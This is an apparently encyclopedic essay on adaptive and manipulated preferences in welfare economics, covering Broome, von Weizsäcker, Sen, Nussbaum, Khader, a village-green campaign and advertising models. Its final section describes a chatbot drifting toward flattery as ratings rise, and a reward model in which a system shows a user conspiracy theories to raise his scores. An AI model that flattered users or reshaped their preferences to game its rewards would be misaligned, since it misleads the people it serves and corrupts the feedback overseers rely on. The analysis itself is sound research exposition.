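| Restless islanders | y Pᵢˣ x | x Pᵢʸ y |

The settled islanders come to prefer whichever life they lead, so Preference-Pareto ranks fishing higher if they fish and tourism higher if they work in tourism. If one should always do what is best, they should never switch, however they came to live as they do. If a government forces them out of fishing, they will all object beforehand and approve afterwards. But they would also approve after being forced back, so their later approval does little to justify either move.

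The restless islanders always prefer the other life, a pattern Elster called "counteradaptive". Suppose that each switch costs every islander $100, and that they always want to switch enough to pay it. They start with fishing, unanimously choose tourism, and then unanimously choose fishing again. They are now fishing as before but with $200 less each, which they all think is worse than where they began. Preference-Pareto recommends both switches, and would recommend further ones until the money runs out.

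Asking people to rank whole histories can partly solve this problem. The restless islanders may all prefer a lifetime of fishing to a lifetime of expensive changes, and preference-Pareto then implies that they should keep fishing. This does not help with the settled islanders, who prefer a lifetime of whichever work they are doing at the time, fishing or tourism.

Welfare-Pareto avoids both problems if wellbeing does not depend on current preference. If fishing gives everyone a healthier and more sociable life, x Vᵢ y holds whatever the islanders do now, so fishing is better for both groups. But on the simplest desire theory, whichever life the islanders have settled into is better for them while they lead it, and the two versions of the Pareto principle again have the same implications.

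### Scoring each life by its own tastes

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, explains why we can't compare the utility the settled islanders get from fishing when they have a fisher's tastes with the utility they get from tourism when they have the tastes that go with tourism.

In Broome's example, a person's preferences about comfort (c) and excitement (e) fit the utility function a log c + (1 − a) log e, where a is the weight she gives to comfort. Comfort is addictive, so a equals the amount of comfort she has now, h, divided by 100. Broome writes the function as U(c, e; h), where c and e are the objects of her preferences and h is a cause of them.

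When she has 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, she prefers that life to one with 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement. If she led the second life, she would prefer it instead. She is therefore like the settled islanders. The table uses natural logarithms to score each life by the tastes of someone who leads it.

| Utility function | 60 comfort, 40 excitement | 40 comfort, 60 excitement |
|---|---|---|
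| a log c + (1 − a) log e | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| The same, divided by a | 6.55 | 9.83 |
| The same, divided by 1 − a | 9.83 | 6.55 |

The two lives are equally good on one function, and each is better on one of the other two. But all three functions represent the same preferences, because dividing by a positive number that depends only on her current tastes never changes which option those tastes favour. Her preferences therefore contain no information about which life is better for her overall.

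Broome finds this error in a 1978 model of addiction by the economist Menahem Yaari. Yaari assumed a Pareto condition across times in one person's life. Under this condition, one sequence of consumption is better for her than another if it gives her more utility at some time and no less at any other time.

Suppose her later utility is w₁w₂ + b₂, where w₁ is the whisky she drinks early on and w₂ and b₂ are the whisky and bread she has later. If she will have 2 units of whisky and 6 of bread, raising her early whisky from 1 unit to 2 raises her later utility from 8 to 10. Yaari's condition counts this as good for her later on. But w₂ + b₂/w₁ represents the same later preferences, and with this function the same change lowers her utility from 8 to 5. Early whisky makes her want whisky more, but that doesn't show whether it is good for her. Yaari avoided the error in a later paper.

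Another response is to treat people's tastes as part of the options they compare. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm suggested including whatever makes two people's preferences differ in the object of those preferences, so that everyone would have the same "fundamental preference". The islanders would then compare fishing, with a fisher's tastes, to tourism, with the tastes that go with it.

Broome replies that people can think about having other tastes, but they judge that prospect by the tastes they already have. He would rather be an academic with an academic's characteristics than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's, because he values adding to knowledge. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference, and he doubts that either is irrational or misinformed. Likewise, the islanders may rank these combined options differently depending on whether they fish or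 work in tourism.

Broome is sure that people's wellbeing can be compared, but he thinks the comparison must rest on something other than preferences. He also doubts that every pair of lives has an objective ranking, so an observer may be unable to determine which of the islanders' two lives is better.

### A ranking made of small improvements

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker also doubts that one can directly compare two states when people have adapted to each. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), he asks instead whether people can get from one state to the other by a series of improvements.

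Von Weizsäcker's definition of adaptive preferences is broader than Elster's and implies no criticism. A person's preferences are adaptive if, whenever she prefers x to y while adapted to y, she would still prefer x to y after adapting to x. The settled islanders meet this condition, and so does anyone whose preferences never change. The restless islanders do not, and von Weizsäcker calls preferences like theirs "anti-adaptive".

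An *improvement path* is a change over time in what a person consumes. At every moment she must like what she has at least as much as what she had just before, judged by her tastes at that moment, and the path must end with a definite improvement. Her tastes adapt to what she consumes, with a delay.

A numerical example shows how such paths can rank the islanders' two lives. Suppose they can move from fishing to tourism in ten steps, each converting a tenth of the boats. Each step towards tourism is worth 1 unit to everyone in the long run. But a change of n steps at once also takes away n²/2 units, because people are not used to it.

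- From fishing, all ten steps at once are worth 10 − 50 = −40, so everyone refuses.
- From tourism, all ten steps back are worth −10 − 50 = −60, so everyone refuses.
- One step towards tourism is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so everyone accepts, gets used to it and accepts the next.
- One step back is worth −1 − 0.5 = −1.5, so everyone refuses.

These islanders are settled, since they reject a sudden change from either life to the other. But they would welcome every step in a series that leads from fishing to tourism, and no such series leads back, so in this sense tourism ranks higher.

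The example assumes a long-run value, whereas von Weizsäcker's theorem derives one from people's changing preferences. Under certain conditions, there is a function V such that V(y) is greater than V(x) if and only if an improvement path leads from x to y for a person who has adapted to x. Preferences must be continuous, each budget must have a single best use, and people must always prefer more of every good. Someone who faces the same prices and income for long enough must end up buying the same things whatever her initial tastes were. Finally, no improvement path may lead back to where it began.

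The 2005 paper assumes that there are no such circles. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), von Weizsäcker derives their absence from the adaptiveness of preferences, given continuity, non-satiation and a regularity condition, and proves the converse. He concludes that welfare economics with changing preferences is possible if and only if those preferences are adaptive. The restless islanders' preferences are not adaptive, and their improvements lead them in a circle.

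Von Weizsäcker sketches an extension to groups, in which everyone has to be on an improvement path. This amounts to a Pareto principle for gradual change. He notes that it assumes "no envy", because a person has to prefer her own small improvement to no change even if her neighbour improves far more.

The theorem is less informative about arrangements that people cannot change gradually. Von Weizsäcker writes that he cannot simply carry it over to goods that come only in whole units, and it is hard to see what the small steps would be between a country where women can vote and one where they can't. The theorem also assumes that people's initial tastes make no difference in the long run, which rules out habits that lock people in permanently. It further assumes that people always want more, which is not true of someone who has come to think that she ought not to have more of anything.

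In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, von Weizsäcker (2014) also argues that institutions can be stable and legitimate only if preferences are adaptive. This is plausible, as people who come to favour the arrangements they live under are less likely to try to overturn them, but the same process also makes bad arrangements more stable.

### Deprivation without complaint

In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), Amartya Sen discusses the observation that a typical rural Indian woman may find a question about her own welfare unintelligible, or may answer it by saying how her family is doing. Some writers conclude that the idea of personal welfare does not apply in such societies. Sen disagrees, arguing that hunger and illness are bad for her even if she has never thought about her own welfare, and that her way of thinking may change once she has paid work or takes part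 in politics.

Sen thinks deprived people often have good reason to limit their desires. If they see no prospect of change, wanting little protects them from disappointment, and it makes sense to take pleasure in "small mercies". A measure of happiness or satisfied desire may then show hardly any deprivation, even though these people are still underfed and overworked.

He therefore looks at people's *capabilities*, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished, avoiding preventable illness, and being able to read. Some of the evidence does not depend on how people see themselves. In the 1980s, Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men, while the less developed countries together had 97. If India had had the average African ratio of women to men, it would have had about 30 million more women.

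An unequal household may teach a woman to put herself last, and Sen also explains how this can help to keep the household unequal. The members of a household gain by cooperating, but their interests conflict over how to divide what they produce. He argues that if one of them places less value on her own wellbeing, the division will tend to be less favourable to her.

Suppose that under x a husband eats first and best, and under y the couple share food according to need. He prefers x because he gets more, and she prefers it because she has come to think it proper. Preference-Pareto therefore ranks x above y. But y is better for her, and if it is slightly worse for him, welfare-Pareto does not rank the two. Requiring everyone's preferences to agree normally protects people who would lose from an arrangement, but it cannot protect those who have come to accept the arrangement.

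A person may sacrifice some of her own wellbeing without having adapted her preferences to limited options. Sen distinguishes a person's wellbeing from her "agency", which includes goals other than her own good. A mother who eats less during a famine so that her children can eat more may know what she is giving up, and she might have made the same choice in any family short of food.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum made a similar argument in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She described malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they did not consider their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they were far less content, and asked the local government for clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. They changed partly because they had learned more, so their earlier contentment may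 have come from ignorance as much as resignation.

Nussbaum thought Elster's account was too narrow in one way and too broad in another. The fox wanted the grapes before giving up on them, but a girl who grows up with no prospect of schooling may never want it. And someone who gives up an impossible ambition to sing opera has not necessarily been harmed. To tell the cases apart, Nussbaum used a list of central capabilities, including bodily health and the ability to use one's mind. She wanted governments to secure these capabilities for everyone, while leaving adults free not to use them. She thought unanimous contentment in a village was no reason to leave it without clean water, though villagers who were given a clinic could still choose not to go to it.

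### Widows and widowers in Singur

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a health survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Sen reported in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) that 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Almost all of the difference came from the answer "indifferent", which 45.6 per cent of the widowers and none of the widows gave.

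Widows were among the most deprived people in rural Bengal, so it is hard to believe that they were so much healthier than widowers. Sen took the figures to show that widows had come to accept poor health as normal. The answers fit this reading, since whether people call their health "indifferent" depends more on their idea of good health than whether they call it "ill".

However, the comparison does not prove it. The figures are self-reports, with no medical examinations of the same people for comparison, and they are not adjusted for differences in age between widows and widowers. They come from one place shortly after a catastrophe. They also concern people's perceptions of their health, not their preferences. A widow who says her health is fine might still prefer a village with a doctor to one without.

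Sen later made a similar comparison between Indian states. Kerala had the highest literacy and longevity but also by far the highest rate of reported illness, while people in Bihar, which had poor schools and medical care, reported very little. He suggested that educated people with access to doctors are better at recognising their illnesses.

In most comparisons between individuals, however, worse-off people report more illness. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Subramanian and others, which used national surveys and found that the odds of reporting illness were about 1.5 times as high for people without formal education as for better-educated people. Their own analysis of a 2014 survey also finds more reported illness among people of lower social and economic status. But a 2002 study of Kerala found that people in the highest spending group were 41 per cent more likely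 to report illness than those in the lowest.

These results count against the idea that poor people generally report less illness than rich people, but they do not show that poor people report all the illness they have. Someone who is ill five times a year and reports three of those illnesses still reports more than someone who is ill twice and reports both. Settling this would require comparing people's reports with clinical diagnoses, and Srinivasan and colleagues say that nobody has yet established a reliable link between the two. It is therefore plausible that deprivation lowers people's standards of good health, but unclear by how much.

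If people's standards for health can adapt, so can their standards for a good life. A woman who expects little may report that she is satisfied with little. An observer who applies welfare-Pareto to reported satisfaction will then approve of the arrangements she has adapted to, just as he would if he used her preferences. Rising expectations can cause the opposite error. Elster considered the possibility that industrialisation raised people's aspirations faster than their standard of living, which would have left them less satisfied even though none of them wanted to go back.

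Adaptation can also distort a list of capabilities. Clark (2009), in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being*, notes that writers often cite adaptation as a reason to prefer the capability approach to measures of utility, but rarely discuss the problems it causes for that approach. Someone has to decide which capabilities matter and how much. If researchers ask poor people, the answers may leave out what those people have given up hoping for, but if they do not ask, the list may reflect only the researchers' own values.

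### Whether adaptation is a fault

Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. Everyone has limited options, and it is often sensible to take up aims that one can achieve. A woman who grows up far from the sea and becomes a devoted mountaineer may owe her passion to what was available, but that is no reason for her to give it up. In his view, if a person can think about a preference, including how she came to have it, and still stand by it, others have no good reason to dismiss it.

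On this view, a group's unanimous preference still counts as long as each member would endorse her own preference. This test counts the mountaineer's preference, and it may exclude those of people who would be dismayed to learn why they want so little. But people also judge their preferences by standards that their circumstances have influenced. The wife who thinks it proper to eat last may endorse this on reflection because she has learned that good wives eat last. The settled islanders pose a further problem. They might sincerely endorse fishing while they fish and tourism after they change, so both preferences would pass the test and the observer would still have no single ranking.

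Dale Dorsey went further in 2017 and called adaptive preferences a "red herring". He held that a preference should not get less weight just because it is adaptive. Suppose two women want to stay in their village, one because she could never leave and the other because her parents happened to praise village life. An observer who discounts only one woman's preference should be able to name something wrong with it besides its history, such as a false belief it rests on or a conflict with what she really values.

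This spares the observer from having to reconstruct how people formed their preferences. If the women in Andhra Pradesh were content because they did not know what dirty water does, their ignorance is the problem, and it would be just as serious if they had always had other options. But if the only concern about a group's preferences is that they were formed under limited options, Dorsey's argument gives the observer no reason to doubt them. A critic can answer that the way a preference formed can be useful evidence of a fault even when it isn't a fault itself. For example, an observer who knows that a group has never had schools has good reason to check whether its members understand what schools offer.

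The philosopher Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), kept the category of adaptive preferences but defined it in terms of human flourishing. On her account, a preference is inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, if she formed it in conditions that do not favour flourishing, and if she would probably change it after scrutinising it and living in better conditions. Khader rejected the idea that people with such preferences lack autonomy. A woman who gives her husband the best food may be making a shrewd bargain, because she depends on his goodwill for her home and safety. She may want to be well fed, but not if it means risking that goodwill.

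Development workers who see such a preference should therefore treat it as a reason to talk to the people who have it, since the workers may be wrong that the preference is bad for those people, or about what would help. Khader called her approach "deliberative perfectionism". It is perfectionist because it relies on a conception of the good life that doesn't depend on what people currently want, and deliberative because the people concerned help work out what that conception is and how it applies to them.

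This means that an observer who distrusts a group's unanimous preference should not simply reverse it. Suppose every wife in a village prefers eating last (x) to demanding an equal share (y), because women who demand one risk being thrown out of the house. Given only those two options, they may all be right to prefer x. By talking with them, the observer might find that they would all prefer a third option (z), in which they can safely ask for more food because they have their own income or a right to stay in the home. Comparing only x and y would not reveal this preference.

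During deliberation, the wives may say only what is safe if their husbands are in the room, or what the aid worker wants to hear if she controls the money. Some people will keep their old preference even after hearing all the arguments and seeing the alternatives. Khader's approach does not permit outsiders to force these people to change, but it does allow outsiders to go on thinking that the preference is bad for the people who have it.

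## Preferences shaped by an interested party

The islanders who came to like fishing or tourism had state-dependent preferences, but nobody had tried to change what they wanted. Companies, political parties and governments often do try to change what people want, and they may gain from the change. They can then produce the agreement that seems to justify their actions.

Suppose a developer wants to buy a village green owned jointly by 100 households. The green is worth $70 to each household, or $7,000 in all, but only $6,500 to the developer, so no price would satisfy everyone. The developer therefore spends $1,000 on a campaign that makes the green seem shabby and old-fashioned. Afterwards the green is worth only $30 to each household. The developer offers each of them $50, everyone accepts, and the developer makes a $500 profit.

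Once the campaign has worked, everybody prefers the sale, so preference-Pareto ranks it above keeping the green. Normally, someone who needs unanimous support has to offer each person something she already values more than what she gives up. This is much of why unanimity is attractive. But the developer could win the households' support more cheaply by changing their preferences, since $1,000 of advertising lowered their combined asking price by $4,000.

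On the simplest constitutive view, nothing is wrong with the agreement, since the households get what they now prefer. On the evidential view, the agreement is poor evidence of what is good for them, because the developer designed the campaign to lower a price, not to improve anyone's judgement. On the authority view, it matters whether the decision was still the households' own, which depends on how the developer changed their minds.

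### Informing, persuading and manipulating

The developer could have lowered the value of the green from $70 to $30 by informing the households, for example by publishing a genuine soil test showing that the grass is full of lead. It could have persuaded them by arguing at a public meeting that young families need homes more than the village needs a lawn. Or it could have manipulated them by paying actors to move in and pose as neighbours who found the green embarrassing. The households end up with the same ranking in all three cases, so the sale always counts as an improvement under preference-Pareto.

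Informing people changes what they believe about their options. Persuading them can also change what they care about, but it does so through arguments and appeals they can recognise and weigh. In *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics* (2011), the economist Ian Steedman draws a related distinction, using a model in which people want goods for their characteristics, such as warmth in a coat. An advertiser can truthfully tell people how warm the coat is or make them care more about warmth, and both may lead to the same purchase.

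In practice, information is hard to separate from persuasion. Steedman points out that nobody can describe a product completely, so one can criticise a seller only for leaving out relevant facts, and people will disagree about which facts are relevant. He also imagines an advertisement that falsely claims a product is in fashion, and the claim becomes true because enough people believe it.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. The actors in the village would fit the same pattern, though they use no information technology. A review in the online law journal Jotwell notes that bribes, threats and new evidence are not manipulation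 on this account, because the person can see what the other party is doing.

However, some apparently manipulative tactics are open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do something. He might nag her, or make clear that he will sulk or withdraw his friendship if she refuses. Tonya knows what Irving is doing, but many people would still call it manipulation.

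The philosopher Robert Noggle's account can cover more of these cases. He holds that manipulation is a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone violate what he himself takes to be the norms for belief, desire or emotion. For example, Irving manipulates Tonya if he makes her feel guilty while thinking that she has nothing to feel guilty about. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but rejects it. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account "influencer-centered" because it depends on the influencer's standards.

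On Noggle's account, if the developer sincerely but wrongly believes that the green is poisonous, it does not manipulate anyone by saying so. The households' preference for selling is still as badly founded as if the developer had lied. An observer who excluded only manipulated preferences would therefore have to deal separately with preferences based on honest mistakes.

### Which preferences should judge the change

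An observer might try to deal with the problem without asking how the developer changed people's minds. There are three obvious tests for a change that also alters preferences:

- **Earlier preferences:** everyone must favour the change by the preferences she had before the campaign.
- **Later preferences:** everyone must favour it by the preferences she has afterwards.
- **Both:** everyone must favour it by both sets of preferences.

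The tests give different results if we vary the campaign. In each row of the table, the developer pays $50 per household for the green and profits. In the second row, the green is worth only $30 to each household when they sell it. The developer then advertises houses with gardens on another estate, and the villagers come to value open space so much that they regret the sale. In the third row, the green is never worth as much as the price.

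| Value of the green, before and after the campaign | Household's gain by earlier preferences | Household's gain by later preferences | Earlier test | Later test | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70, then $30 | −$20 | +$20 | Blocks | Allows | Blocks |
| $30, then $70 | +$20 | −$20 | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| $45, then $30 | +$5 | +$20 | Allows | Allows | Allows |

The later test offers the least protection against a skilled manipulator, because a campaign passes if it works well enough. A change and then its reversal can also both pass, as with the settled islanders. If a conservation group ran a campaign that raised the value of the green to $70 again, buying it back for $50 per household would pass the later test.

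The earlier test blocks the sale after the developer's original campaign. But it would also block the sale if the genuine soil test had lowered the value from $70 to $30, which would hold people to a preference based on ignorance. The earlier test also needs a starting date. Otherwise the developer could campaign this year, make its offer next year, and claim that $30 is what the green was worth to people beforehand.

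Requiring both blocks the sales in the first two rows, but it also blocks the sale after the soil test. It also favours the existing arrangement. Suppose the developer has run its original campaign and bought the green before anyone applies this requirement. Buying the green back for $50 per household would fail, because the households value it at only $30. Neither the sale nor its reversal passes, so the developer keeps the green.

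Steedman considers judging by both sets of preferences and hoping that they agree. If they don't, he thinks it is unclear how to combine them, even when the later preferences are better informed. One option might be slightly better than another by the informed preferences but much worse by the uninformed ones. Following the informed preferences seems right if the uninformed ones were only mistaken, but less so if the campaign also changed what people care about.

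The choice of test sometimes makes no difference. In one of Steedman's models, a trader uses up some of her own goods to change another trader's tastes. Say Ann has 20 apples and Ben has 30 loaves. Ben values an apple as much as a loaf, so they swap 10 apples for 10 loaves. If Ann first spends 2 apples on advertising, Ben comes to value an apple at two loaves, and she can sell him 7 apples for 14 loaves.

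| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Without advertising | 10 apples, 10 loaves | 10 apples, 20 loaves |
| With advertising | 11 apples, 14 loaves | 7 apples, 16 loaves |

Ben ends up with less of both goods, so he is worse off by his earlier tastes, his later tastes, and any others on which more food is better. He still trades willingly because, given his new tastes, he has no reason to refuse. An observer who looked only at the swap would see nothing wrong with it. To see that the advertising made him worse off, one has to compare the whole sequence with what would have happened without the advertising.

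### Wants that production creates

Economists have argued about created wants mostly in connection with advertising. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith attacked the assumption that a rich society is better off if it produces more. The usual defence is that production satisfies people's wants. Galbraith replied that in rich societies production also creates those wants, passively when people see what their neighbours have bought, and actively through advertising. He called this the dependence effect.

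Galbraith imagined a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts one day and kitchenware the next. It would make sense to help him find shirts and kitchenware. But if he had bred the demons himself, and feeding them only stirred them up, he might be better off with fewer demons. Galbraith also compared economists to a humanitarian who raises money for hospital beds while ignoring that the town doctor is running people over to keep the beds full. He concluded that welfare may be no greater at a higher level of production than at a lower one.

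Galbraith also argued that wants cannot be very urgent if advertisers have to create them, since no one has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. In a later edition of the book, he put total advertising spending in 1987 at about $110 billion, though he acknowledged that not all of it went into creating wants.

The economist Friedrich Hayek responded in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He thought our innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. Nobody wanted literature before people produced it, and schools deliberately teach children to like it. If a want were unimportant because production had created it, literature, music and painting would be worthless.

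This is a good answer to the claim that created wants are not urgent, but it does not fully answer the story about the demons. Someone who learns to love Jane Austen gains a pleasure she did not have before. If an advertisement makes someone anxious about her breath and she buys mouthwash, she may only get back to where she started, minus the price of the mouthwash. Each person prefers having the product once she has the want. But, as with Broome's woman who gets used to comfort, her current preferences may not show whether she is better off than she would have been with neither the want nor the product.

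Hayek also distinguished influencing what people want from determining it. Producers all try to shape consumers' tastes, but they compete with each other, and consumers also learn from each other's experience. He admitted that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want, but he thought no producer could.

Competition does limit what one shampoo company can do to its rivals' customers. It offers less protection against a message on which all the sellers agree. Steedman mentions advertising by the whole British hat industry to sell more hats of any brand, and a potato campaign paid for by farmers, packers, processors and merchants. The developer in the village has no competitors for the green at all. (Recommender systems and chatbots, which can adapt their influence to one person at a time, raise the question again.)

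### Judging advertising by fixed tastes

In *Advertising and Welfare*, Dixit and Norman (1978) used standard welfare economics to study advertising that changes tastes. They measured its effects by a single set of tastes, either people's tastes before the advertising or their tastes after it, and found that firms advertise too much by either standard.

A numerical example illustrates their argument. A firm is the only seller of a product that costs $2 per unit to make. At a price of P dollars, people buy 10 − P units, so the firm makes the most profit by charging $6 and selling 4 units. After an advertising campaign, people buy 12 − P units, so the firm charges $7 and sells 5.

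The table gives the buyers' surplus in both situations, measured first by their earlier tastes and then by their later ones. Surplus is what their purchases are worth to them in money minus what they pay.

| | Earlier tastes | Later tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' surplus from 4 units at $6 | $8 | $16 |
| Buyers' surplus from 5 units at $7 | $2.50 | $12.50 |
| Change for buyers | −$5.50 | −$3.50 |
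| Change in profit, before paying for the campaign | +$9 | +$9 |
| Total change, before paying for the campaign | +$3.50 | +$5.50 |

The firm will run the campaign if it costs less than $9. But if it costs more than $5.50, the total change is negative by both sets of tastes. If it costs between $3.50 and $5.50, the total change is positive by the later tastes and negative by the earlier ones.

Dixit and Norman's general result concerns small changes in the amount of advertising:

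1. A little more advertising raises the price slightly. On the units people were already buying, the firm's gain from the higher price equals the buyers' loss.
2. The firm counts this transfer as a benefit, but it adds nothing to the total for buyers and firm together. The firm's benefit from the extra advertising is therefore greater than society's.
3. It hardly matters which tastes one uses. They give different values to the few extra units people buy, but for a small change this difference is negligible.
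4. A firm that maximises its profit keeps advertising until the last dollar it spends brings in only a dollar. The total benefit of that last dollar is then less than a dollar, so it would have been better to advertise a little less.

This argument assumes that advertising raises the price, as it does in the example. It also relies on adding up gains and losses, which the Pareto principle does not involve. In the example, even a free campaign would fail all three tests, because the buyers would still lose by both sets of tastes. Yet every sale at $7 is voluntary, and given the buyers' new tastes, each sale can count as an improvement under preference-Pareto even though the campaign that made it possible does not.

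In a comment also titled *Advertising and Welfare*, Carl Shapiro (1980) objected that the argument fails when there is more than one consumer. It assumes that the goods people bought before the advertising were already going to those who would value them most afterwards. Suppose Ann buys the only available ticket to a concert. An advertisement then makes the ticket worth $50 to Ben, while it is still worth $20 to Ann. Judged by tastes after the advertisement, moving the ticket from Ann to Ben produces a gain of $30, which the model leaves out. So advertising might do more good by those later tastes than Dixit and Norman allowed.

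Another objection is that the comparison should include the extra value advertising gives to things people were already buying. In the example, the buyers' surplus was $8 by their old tastes and is now $12.50 by their new ones, a difference of $4.50. But the buyers lose if both situations are judged by the same tastes, whether old or new. The $4.50 comes from judging each situation by the tastes that go with it, the method Broome criticised in his discussion of addiction. It is a real gain only if both figures measure the same thing, which requires that the buyers' basic preferences stayed the same.

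### Advertising as something people consume

Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, treat an advertisement as one more thing that people consume. It is a complement to the advertised product, meaning that having more of one makes the other more attractive, as with cinema and popcorn. A person's utility is U(x, y, A), where x is the amount of the advertised product, y is everything else and A is the advertising. Raising A makes her want more x but does not change the function U.

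According to *Accounting for Tastes*, a Chicago Booth article about their work, one reason they take this approach is that expensive cars and prestigious restaurants also put social and psychological pressure on people, but economists don't say that these change anyone's tastes. The theory also explains psychologists' finding that people pay more attention to advertisements for a car after they have bought it. If the advertisement makes the car more attractive, owning the car should make the advertisement more attractive.

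Becker and Murphy call an advertisement a good if people would pay to see it, and a bad if they would have to be paid. Chicago Booth reports that they think many radio and television advertisements are bads, which produce anxiety, envy or guilt but still increase sales, just as divorce makes people worse off and may lead them to drink more. On this view, television programmes compensate viewers for watching the advertisements.

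If preferences are stable, earlier and later tastes are the same, so there is no need to choose between the three tests. One can ask directly whether people prefer the situation with advertising to the one without. Suppose the village households still enjoy the green as much as before, but the developer's campaign has made them ashamed of it. For as long as they keep it, the shame is as bad for each household as losing $40.

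| Situation | Value to each household |
|---|---|
| No campaign, keep the green | $70 |
| Campaign, sell the green | $50 |
| Campaign, keep the green | $30 |

After the campaign, every household prefers to sell, but they would all rather the campaign had never happened. An observer who applies Preference-Pareto can therefore reject the developer's plan as a whole, provided they compare it with having no campaign and not just with keeping the green after the campaign.

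It is hard to know whether people's preferences really are stable. The households would sell for $50 whether they were ashamed of the green or had sincerely stopped caring about it, so their willingness to sell does not show which is the case. If they had stopped caring, they would not look back on the days before the campaign as better.

The $4.50 gain in the previous example has the same problem. If the campaign also caused the buyers $6 worth of anxiety, whatever they bought, they would be $1.50 worse off overall but would still buy the same 5 units at the same price. Detecting this harm requires evidence about the advertising itself, such as whether people would pay to avoid it. People's choices between two television channels provide some evidence of this kind. But, as Steedman complains, nobody can easily avoid advertisements on billboards and the sides of buses.

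### Accepting how a preference arose

If people's preferences can really change, an observer who wants to treat the soil test and the actors differently has to ask how the change came about. In a 1987 article on persuasive advertising that Steedman discusses, Roger Crisp argued that many people strongly desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason, and that everyone ought to have this desire. We may be glad when a film or a sermon persuades us, but Crisp thought that persuasive advertising can override people's autonomy and treat them merely as a means to a sale.

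This suggests a historical test, similar to Bruckner's for adaptive preferences, on which a preference counts only if the person would accept how it arose. In the philosopher John Christman's 1991 version, a preference fails the test if she resisted the process that produced it, or would have resisted if she had paid attention to it. She must also be able to reflect on the process without self-deception or anything else that prevents her from thinking clearly.

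The historical test separates cases that the three earlier tests treat alike. The households would probably not mind having learned about the lead, so their wish to sell after the soil test counts. They would probably be furious to learn that their new neighbours were actors, so their wish to sell after that campaign doesn't count, and preference-Pareto doesn't support the sale. They may still want to sell once they know the truth, this time for reasons they accept, so it doesn't follow that they should keep the green.

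A common objection is that every preference has causes the person did not choose. Parents, schools, friends and markets shape what people want long before they can judge these influences. If a preference counted only when a person had chosen its causes, she would have had to choose them on the basis of earlier preferences, whose causes she would also have had to choose. Eventually this chain reaches preferences whose causes she did not choose, so none of her preferences would count.

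Christman's version avoids the most direct form of this objection, because it requires only that a person would not resist the causes of her preference, not that she chose them. Hayek's love of Austen can meet this condition even though it did not originate with him. But people's standards for judging an influence may come from the same source as the influence, as with the wife who has learned that good wives eat last. If the developer has run the village school for thirty years and taught everyone to admire clever salesmanship, the villagers may laugh when they hear about the actors, and sell anyway. One could require them to accept the origin of these standards as well, but they would have to judge that origin by further standards, and the regress would start again.

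The observer could limit the regress by looking at the developer's methods instead of the villagers' reactions, and asking whether each method would have worked if everyone had known who was paying for it and why. The soil test would still have worked, as long as people could check the result. The actors probably would not have, except perhaps on people who had gone to the developer's school. This is easier to investigate than a lifetime of influences, but it misses open pressure such as Irving's nagging.

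The origin of a preference also does not determine whether satisfying it is good for the person. The two smokers might fully accept how they came to prefer cheap tobacco, but the tobacco would still be bad for them. If Irving nags Tonya until she wants to see a doctor, she may resent the nagging, but the appointment may still save her life.

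## AI systems that change what their users prefer

A company that trains an AI system on its users' choices can change what they want without anyone planning it, whereas the developer who wanted the village green had to plan a campaign to change the households' preferences. Recommender systems, which pick the videos or posts a person sees next, learn from what people click on. Chatbots such as ChatGPT learn partly from people's ratings of their answers. In both cases, the system's output can affect the later choices and ratings that it learns from.

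### How the loop works

Suppose a chatbot can answer questions about personal problems either frankly or flatteringly.

1. The company shows users both kinds of answer, and 55 per cent prefer the flattering one.
2. The company trains the chatbot to give answers that users rate highly, so it flatters more.
3. Users get used to this. Some of them start to find frank answers cold, and the share who prefer flattery rises to 65 per cent.
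4. The company sees the higher figure, concludes that the chatbot has improved, and trains it on the new ratings.

The third step can happen without anyone at the company intending it. Ratings rise both when the answers suit users better and when users come to like the answers they get, and the training process does not distinguish between the two cases. The company is in effect applying the later-preferences test to people whose preferences it has helped to form.

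The same figures could have other causes. Many users may have always liked flattery and only needed time to notice it, or people who disliked it may have stopped using the chatbot, which would raise the average even if nobody had changed their mind. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to tell these explanations apart.

### Rewards that depend on the person's state

Many training methods give each of an AI system's actions a numerical score, called a reward, and adjust the system to maximize the total. They usually assume that the scoring rule stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They write the reward as R_θ(s, a, s′), where s is the current situation, a is the system's action and s′ is the situation that follows. They add θ to represent the user's "cognitive state", which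 covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her evaluation. An action can change θ as well as s, so the same user may score the same event differently at different times.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. He scores each showing at −100 when he holds his original views and at +100 when he is a conspiracy theorist. To keep the sums simple, doing nothing always scores 0 here, and there are three rounds.

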